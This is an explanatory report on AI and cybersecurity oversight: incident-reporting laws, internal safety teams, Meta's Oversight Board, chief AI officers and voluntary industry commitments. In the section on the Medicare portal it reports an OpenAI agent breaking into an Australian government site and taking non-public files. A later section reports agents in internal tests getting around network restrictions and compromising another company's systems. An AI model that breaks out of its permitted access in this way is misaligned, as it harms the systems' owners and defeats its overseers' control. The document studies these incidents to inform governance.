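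The board's best-known report, which DHS published in April 2024, was about a breach at Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys, a digital secret that proves a user has logged in. They used it to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

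Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the board still concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after manual replacement contributed to an outage, and had not automated the process.

The review changed Microsoft's conduct before it was over. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation and told the board in November, but left the post online. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

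Microsoft did more after publication, announcing in May 2024 that it would tie part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and that 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to it. By September it had moved its signing keys into systems that store and replace them automatically, which dealt with the weakness the board had found.

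It is hard to say how much of this was the board's doing. Microsoft had launched its security programme in November 2023, during the review. It also had other reasons to act, since it suffered a second embarrassing breach in January 2024, this time by Russian hackers, and the federal government is a very large customer. But the board's official report listed specific failures, which gave Congress something to question Smith about and made vague reassurances harder to get away with.

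The arrangement depended on Microsoft's willingness to talk and on the administration's willingness to keep the board. Biden had ordered the board to start by reviewing the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian spies entered federal networks through a software update, but the board never did. In January 2025, days into Donald Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, while the board was still investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

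That investigation ended without a report, and the board could no longer check whether Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government had followed its 25 recommendations. An administration could not have closed the NTSB in the same way, because that would take an act of Congress.

### Reporting cyber incidents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks showed how little the government learned from voluntary reports. Companies in critical sectors will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

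More than four years after the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed, critical infrastructure operators still don't have to report incidents to CISA. The Act left the details to a rule, which CISA proposed in April 2024 and was supposed to finish by October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to a shutdown at DHS. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

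The Act is meant to get candid reports from companies that fear punishment. CISA can use a report to warn other likely victims, and must share it with other federal agencies within 24 hours. But regulators can't base a penalty on it, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence in court. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the attorney general. The public gets only anonymised summaries of the reports.

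### Reporting on AI models

The first federal reporting duty for AI developers lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, security and safety test results. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have a common standard to meet. Two developers could therefore both report that their models had passed a biological weapons test, even if one test was much harder than the other.

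Commerce could study the results but could not use the reporting duty to stop a release. The Act treats such information as confidential. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The duty bound companies, but it rested on an executive order, so it was as easy to abolish as the Cyber Safety Review Board.

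States have since written reporting duties into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised companies.

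A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state does. An incident report contains only what the developer noticed and considered serious, while an auditor can look for what the developer missed. But like the NTSB, an auditor can't order the developer to change a model.

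The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report to national authorities.

| Duty | Who receives the report | What the recipient may do | What the public sees |
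|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (awaiting final rule) | CISA | Warn others, share with agencies, subpoena a silent company | Anonymised quarterly summaries |
| Defense Production Act order (revoked) | Commerce Department | Study the results | Nothing routinely |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Share with other officials; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
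| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Assess developers; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | Annual report by the office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Demand information, require changes or withdrawal, seek fines | Nothing routinely |

Only the EU office can follow up a report by ordering a developer to change or withdraw a model. The American laws mainly penalize developers for failing to report or to follow their own published plans.

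None of these duties gives a safety institute a right to the reports, though most let the recipient pass them on. They also don't require a developer to respond publicly to an institute's recommendations, whereas the Transportation Secretary must respond publicly to the NTSB's.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

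- On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way into the Medicare portal. It retrieved both public and non-public files.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily sweep of the inbox.
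- On 15 September the agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
- The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute learned of the breach only nine days after the email.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. But the flaw had let a stranger run commands on a government server without a password, and for 83 days, while another attacker could have found it, nobody told the people who could fix it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

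A reporting duty would have shortened the 83-day wait by less than one might expect, because the time limit usually starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to document this one. If the clock had started on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have brought the news forward by 26 days and a 15-day limit by 14. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agent had done. Better monitoring would have helped more than a tighter deadline, though a duty to report incidents gives a company a reason to look for them.

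Requiring the victim to report, as CIRCIA does, would not have helped, because Services Australia didn't know it was a victim. When an AI agent causes the harm, its developer may be the only one with a record of it.

California's law probably didn't cover the breach either, although OpenAI is a Californian company. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly breaks into a foreign government's website while doing research seems to fall outside all of them. Legislators set a high threshold so that developers wouldn't have to report trivial faults, but this means legislators may not hear about the near misses that come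 before a catastrophe.

The email took nine days to pass through the Australian government, which shows that the recipient needs to prepare too. A law naming one office, with somebody on duty at night, would have removed most of that delay. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Too few reports, or too many

Companies under-report when they can. In 2022 the FBI secretly infiltrated the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could compare the gang's list of victims with the FBI's own files. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. Most victims had no legal duty to do so, but a duty changes little if nobody can detect when it is breached.

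A fine of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a large developer in California and New York. Suppose a developer expects to lose $5 million in business if it admits to an incident, and sees a 20% chance of being found out if it doesn't. The expected fine is $200,000, so it stays silent unless it also fears the scandal that would follow discovery. California's law tries to raise the chance of discovery by protecting employees who blow the whistle, and this may do more than the fine to encourage reporting.

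In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to collect confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses, because pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. It has no power over pilots, yet it gets information that the FAA could not, which supports the argument of CISA's leaders that a lack of power can encourage candour. But the waiver gives pilots a reason to report only because the FAA has the power to punish them.

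A successful reporting duty can bring in more reports than an agency can handle. CISA has estimated that CIRCIA will produce roughly 25,000 reports a year, and it has had fewer people to read them since the 2025 cuts. Companies may also report trivial incidents as a precaution. After new European privacy rules took effect in 2018, the UK's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week about data breaches, and it said that around a third of them didn't need reporting.

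Reporting duties also overload companies. In 2023, DHS counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes how a single incident can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The staff who write those reports may also be the ones trying to get the attackers out. Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

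Standardized reporting forms are part of the remedy. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form that describes attacks in a standard vocabulary, so that analysts can more easily spot when several reports concern the same campaign. A common form that every agency accepted would help companies as well.

The hardest objection to answer is that a report achieves nothing if its recipient can't act on it. California's emergency office knows about earthquakes and wildfires, but it will need to find people who can tell a minor software fault from the first sign of a dangerous model. Even with them, it can't make the developer change anything. The Commerce Department was in much the same position when it received test results in 2024.

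But a report can be useful to someone other than the official who receives it. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could fix the hole in its own website once it knew about it, without any power over OpenAI. Reports of this kind are valuable if they reach the victim quickly. A report that a model can help an amateur attack hospitals is different, because thousands of hospitals would have to improve their defences, while the developer could remove much of the danger by repairing one model. The recipient then has to persuade the developer to act, or find somebody who can compel it.

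A duty to reply could help an institute persuade developers, but the NTSB's 90-day deadline is too slow for AI. A developer may release several models in that time, and a reply that arrives after a release can't delay it. An institute would need a reply within days, before the launch. It might also have to keep the exchange secret until the developer had fixed the flaw, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. Secrecy would remove much of the embarrassment that makes the duty work, at least until the institute could publish.

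## Oversight offices inside companies and agencies

A safety institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a model has to persuade another organisation to fix it. A responsible-AI team works inside the company that builds the model and checks the company's products for possible harm. The team can examine a model while colleagues are still building it, and the chief executive can order those colleagues to fix it. But the chief executive also sets the launch date and the team's budget, and can close the team. Similarly, chief AI officers in government agencies depend on their agency heads, and the National Cyber Director depends on the president.

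### Where an office can intervene

Suppose a developer's own safety team finds that a new model will guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's network. The team may have four chances to do something about it:

1. Design review takes place before the company builds the product. It is optional if the product manager decides whether to invite the team. It is much harder to avoid if the project gets no money or computing time until the team has approved the plan.
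2. A release checklist comes just before launch. If the manager can tick "safety review done" whatever the team concluded, the checklist changes little. It has more force if the company cannot release the model without the team's signature.
3. Escalation takes a disagreement to the chief executive or the board. The team may never get that far if it has to go through the manager responsible for the launch. A rule that sends every unresolved objection upwards, and requires a written answer, removes that obstacle.
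4. Public reporting tells outsiders what the team found. Companies mostly choose what to publish, unless a law such as California's SB 53 requires it.

What happens at each decision point if nobody acts determines who has to make the case before the deadline: the oversight team if the model launches by default, or the product manager if it waits.

### What people in these jobs describe

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Interviewees most commonly described employers that acted only under outside pressure, so some asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias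 in models that were heading for release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have the power to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so this is evidence of what advocates wanted, not of whether such a veto works.

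*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies. It calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support person by person, without the authority to require changes before a launch. Colleagues were generally friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that might delay a release. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when a major change was expensive.

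Some ethics workers got further by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This approach works when safety and quality coincide, but it gives a team few arguments when the safest choice is not to launch. Companies also judged staff by measures such as revenue and user numbers, which an ethics review rarely improved. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that the work depended on. One intern's team had three bosses in three months. Another worker left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if he did.

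Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. The study also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure doesn't show how often recommendations are rejected, since an auditor with one rejected recommendation out of 50 would count.

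These studies are now old, and companies have since given the work more structure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Since 2023, studies have more often described dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and compulsory checklists, and employers have begun to judge some staff partly on the quality of their documentation. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies did not prioritise responsible-AI work over other AI development. Start-ups had even more trouble supporting it than large companies did.

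A smaller study suggests the same is true outside the West. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. Interviewees described organisational resistance and inertia, and some risks to vulnerable users were discovered only after release. More than half had done this work for less than a year, so they may have had little standing to insist on fixes.

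*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) offers some of the few numbers on what helps. It compared product managers' habits with conditions in their companies, and found that committed leadership was associated with odds of each responsible practice that were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high. If 20% of managers took a precaution without committed leadership, those ratios would mean that about 33% to 52% took it with committed leadership. These differences are large, but companies with committed leaders may also have better staff or stricter customers, so the comparison cannot show that the leaders caused them.

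Regulation helps too. Deng and colleagues found that staff often won support for their work by pointing to existing or expected laws. Such laws can therefore strengthen an internal office even before a regulator enforces them, because the office can present its advice as a way to avoid trouble later.

Most of this evidence is people's accounts of their own jobs. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Much of the work these studies describe concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, so the findings may not apply to a team that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

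### Teams that companies cut or merged

A company can also weaken an internal office by reorganising it. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), several companies closed or heavily cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, for example, closed a team that helped product designers apply its AI principles, but kept the separate office that wrote the rules. The company could still say it had a responsible-AI programme, but fewer people were left to work with designers early on, when advice is easiest to follow.

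*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a wider restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

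The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to join projects earlier. Merging safety with research could make that easier, so it is not necessarily a demotion. But the same vice-president is then responsible for both the pace of research and the objections that would slow it down. A separate head of safety could at least take a dispute with the head of research to someone above them both.

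OpenAI's written procedure also separates advice from decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's rule that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can "approve or reject". A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, so outsiders know little about what effect this power has had.

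### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has left a much better public record. The Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and took its first cases in October 2020. It is separate from Meta, with outside experts as members and a trust that pays for it, but Meta funds the trust. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company has promised enough to keep the Board running through 2028.

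The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's recommendations about Meta's rules require only a public response, much like the transport safety board's recommendations to the Transportation Secretary.

In January 2021, Facebook's Oversight Board ordered the company to restore a French post about an unproven COVID-19 treatment and recommended a less severe approach to such misinformation. Facebook restored the post but refused to loosen its policy, as the Verge reported in *Facebook says it won’t loosen COVID-19 policies after Oversight Board request*. That choice was defensible in the middle of a pandemic, and the Board could not overrule it.

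Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which is Meta's own account. How many it has carried out depends on who is counting and what they count:

- *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) reports that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board has elsewhere used a very similar percentage for recommendations that Meta had implemented or was making progress on, so a quarter may be a low estimate of those still unfinished.
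- Meta listed 89 recommendations in its update for the second half of 2025. It called 21 complete, 49 in progress and 17 long-term, and planned no further updates on two. That makes 24% complete, but the list probably leaves out most of the work Meta finished earlier.
- Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter* gives a much lower early figure. In one quarter of 2022, Meta had fully or partly implemented 27% of recommendations, up from 21% in the quarter before.

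Counting partial adoption can greatly raise the adoption rate. In December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra protection from automatic removal. According to *Facebook meta cross check program oversight board response*, Meta agreed to adopt 11 fully and 15 partly. The rate is 34% if only full adoption counts and 81% if partial adoption is included.

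The Oversight Board checks Meta's claims against published evidence. Its tracking table has a category for recommendations that Meta says it has implemented or already followed, but without publishing proof. The table also records refusals. After an automated system removed a post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nudity, the Board recommended letting users appeal such removals to a human reviewer. Meta declined after assessing whether this was feasible.

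Some recommendations did change what users could say or learn. According to the Board's five-year report, Instagram posts containing "marg bar Khamenei", a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, rose by 29% after a 2022 decision. Turner reports that Meta also began giving users clearer notices when it removed posts at a government's request, and that its rate of notifying them rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures come from the two organisations with the most reason to show that the Board works, but unlike a count of accepted recommendations, they measure behaviour.

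The Board's advice may therefore have had more effect than its orders. Users appealed more than 250,000 posts in that quarter of 2022, and the Board can rule on only a tiny fraction of such appeals, while a change to a rule affects everyone who posts. But Meta decides when to follow the advice. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. The Board's remit has still continued to grow. In June 2026 the Board issued its first ruling on a permanent account ban and called for a fair appeals process (MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026)).

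### Chief AI officers

American agencies have given their internal AI officials something closer to a right to stop a system. In March 2024 OMB, the White House budget office, told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. It also set minimum safeguards, such as testing and an impact assessment, for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency that had not put them in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or waiver.

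The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, but had to explain in writing why applying it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and report the decision to OMB. The officer could also revoke a waiver later. This reversed the usual position of a corporate ethics team, because the safeguard applied unless a manager persuaded the officer to waive it.

OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept this arrangement. The new version combined the two groups of sensitive systems into one "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to comply. It also exempts small, short pilot projects that the chief AI officer certifies. Each large agency must have an AI governance board, led by its deputy secretary or an equivalent official, which gives the officer regular access to the agency's leadership.

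Chief AI officers are expected to promote their agencies' use of AI as well as oversee it. When OMB issued the 2025 memorandum, the White House described them as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer who knows the agency's systems well may be good at both jobs, but one whose superiors want more AI will find it easier to sign a waiver than to tell a colleague to switch a system off. The duty to stop a non-compliant system falls on the agency as a whole, so the officer may need a more senior official to enforce it.

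A count of the systems that agencies stopped, changed or excused would show how officers use these powers. The memorandum requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers, but a waiver count alone would be hard to interpret, because an agency with no waivers might be following every rule or might have avoided classifying its systems as high-impact.

The chief AI officers also have a council, which OMB must convene and chair. Officers can use it to learn how another agency tested a similar system, but it has no power over the agencies. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan made the council the main place for agencies to coordinate their adoption of AI. That month, three weeks after OMB's deadline for convening the council, MeriTalk could find no current information about its membership or functions, and OMB didn't reply to questions. The council may have been meeting privately,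 but it is unlikely to put much public pressure on an agency if outsiders can't find out who belongs to it or what it does.

### Ninety-four requirements and ten groups

An agency's chief AI officer also has to deal with many other bodies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch, not including the chief AI officers' council. It also counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025 in laws, executive orders and guidance.

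Several federal science and AI bodies have duties that overlap considerably. The White House science office, the National Science and Technology Council and a separate council of outside advisers all advise the president on science and technology. Beneath the National Science and Technology Council, a select committee and a subcommittee both coordinate federal AI work. A working group also coordinates AI research across agencies.

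Dividing the work among ten groups probably weakens each one's influence. An agency that dislikes one group's advice may find another with a different view, and a group that gets no response can assume somebody else is pursuing the matter. Officials who sit on several committees also have less time for each. But the groups are not fully independent of one another, since the science office runs or supports many of them. Some division also makes sense, because the people who fund AI research need different expertise from those who buy software.

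Unlike the other offices, OMB can issue instructions that agencies must follow. GAO counted 15 requirements that OMB itself must meet, and delays at OMB can hold up other offices. In 2023, GAO found that agencies could not write plans for following OMB's AI guidance because OMB had not yet issued it.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that December, and agencies had implemented only four by July 2025. This is a poor result even for such a short period, though GAO normally judges agencies after four years. GAO did not examine whether the number of groups caused the delay. A change of president and the replacement of Joe Biden's AI order also disrupted the work, so the link between the number of groups and weak influence remains an inference.

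### Whether a right to delay matters most

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an office that can only recommend a halt does not have control. It calls for companies to name the person who can stop a system, show that this person has used the power or tested it in front of outside observers, and publish how many decisions changed after someone objected. This count is a better measure than the number of halted launches, because a team that gets problems fixed early may never need to halt anything.

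No study compares similar companies with and without a right to delay launches, so the case for it rests on anecdotes and on reasoning about incentives. In the anecdotes, which are fairly consistent, ethics workers could get help with improvements that took little effort but struggled when their advice threatened a launch date. A right to delay would change the outcome in those cases. Seniority and a route to the board help a team get a hearing, but the people who hear it may still prefer to launch.

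A safety team's right to delay releases also depends on having enough staff. Suppose a company plans 50 releases a year and the team can properly review 30. If review is optional, the other 20 launch without it. If every release needs the team's approval, those 20 wait, or tired reviewers approve them after a glance. Unless the company hires more reviewers, managers will press for exemptions, the chief executive may grant them, and the team may soon lose its veto.

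Power over releases can also come too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. None of this required releasing a model, so a safety team would have needed the right to stop internal tests and enough people to work out what the traffic meant.

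People must also be able to use the power without ruining their careers. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it. A stopped line usually restarts quickly, but postponing a model might cost a developer months of sales, so the person who orders that delay needs much stronger protection, especially if the chief executive sets their pay.

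An outside rule can at least stop a company from abolishing an oversight job. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems*, NHS England's standards for health software require both the manufacturer and the organisation using the product to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, and is accountable for the product's safety documents. A manufacturer could still choose someone who would go along with its wishes, but that person would risk losing their professional registration as well as their job.

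## Public commitments and the threat of compulsion

A company can abandon a public promise as easily as it can close an internal safety team, unless someone outside the company imposes consequences. Governments have still relied heavily on promises from AI companies, because a president or minister can obtain them in weeks without passing a law. Some evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from two older industries that began to regulate themselves after disasters.

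### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies expected much tougher regulation, so their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Every member had to promise to follow the programme's principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with neighbours. The association did not require outside inspections for many years, and it did not expel members that fell short.

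King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical firms that had not joined. They used the emissions that more than 3,000 facilities had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. For each year, they compared each firm's pollution with the amount expected given the size and line of business of its plants.

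The industry's emissions were falling throughout the period, so a member could truthfully report that it had joined the programme and then cut pollution. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did little to cause the cuts. That comparison is imperfect because firms chose whether to join. Lenox and Nash (2003) found that the more polluting chemical firms were more likely to sign up, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. But dirtier firms usually have cheaper cuts available, so one might have expected them to improve faster. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later matched members' plants with similar ones and found an even worse result, with members' plants polluting about 16% more than they otherwise would have.

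The same two researchers also found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. Companies may have kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest, since an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO is a private body and can't close a reactor. It sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, grades the plant from 1 to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive. Chief executives also learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses those with the worst grades.

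INPO also had much stronger backing than Responsible Care. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers its grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argued that the NRC's presence in the background was essential to INPO's influence. His title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

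INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner resisted the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure had failed on its own, but INPO's detailed criticism became very hard to ignore once the regulator had acted.

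American reactors became far more reliable over the following two decades. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules and owners closed some of the worst plants. No American operator stayed outside INPO, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison.

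Nuclear operators also had the advantage that most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could let their engineers help a neighbouring plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a safety practice that delays one of them helps the rest.

### A race with and without penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled this kind of competition in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. In their model, developers race to be first with a technology. Each can take safety precautions, or skip them to go faster at the risk of a disaster. The model tracks how these strategies spread as developers copy whichever is doing best.

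A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100:

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50.
- If only one rushes, it wins unless it has an accident, which happens 30% of the time and gives the prize to its careful rival. Rushing is then worth 70 and being careful 30.
- If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, but there is a 30% chance that an accident ruins the prize. That leaves each with 35.

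A developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 30 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 35, although each would get 50 if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so both developers make it and then break it.

With a penalty of 25 for breaking the promise, the payoff from rushing falls to 45 against a careful rival and 10 against another rusher. Being careful pays more in both cases, 50 and 30, so both developers keep their word. They also have a reason to sign, as long as the agreement takes effect only if both do, because signing gets each of them 50 instead of 35.

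Han and colleagues also compared this with punishing every developer that rushes, whether or not it promised anything. That works when the danger is serious, but it also slows down projects where speed does little harm and brings the benefits sooner. Penalising only broken promises avoids this problem, since developers won't sign up for precautions that aren't worth having. But the result depends on somebody noticing the breach and imposing the penalty, and outsiders often can't see whether a developer skipped a precaution. The model also leaves out people who would suffer from an accident but have no say in whether the developers sign.

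### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises at the Biden White House. Among other things, they said they would have their models tested before release, protect the models' weights from theft, let outsiders report flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Like CISA's Secure by Design pledge, the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

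In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke each promise into specific checks and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had passed them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because describing the defences could help a thief. So the 17% is weak evidence of poor security. But a public promise has little value if the public can't check whether the company kept it. The study also can't show how much the White House changed companies' behaviour, because OpenAI and others were already testing their models before July 2023.

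The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that point.

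Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or said clearly what would make them stop developing a model. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

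The criteria were stricter than what the companies had promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its commitments. The frameworks are also plans, and a company's behavior may be better or worse than its framework suggests. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, which is a fairly poor result for a task that required only a document.

California's SB 53 has since made these frameworks compulsory for large developers, with penalties for those that don't follow their own. This is close to what Han and colleagues recommend, except that developers can't decline to sign. But each developer still writes its own framework and can revise it if following it becomes too expensive.

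### Anthropic's promise to pause

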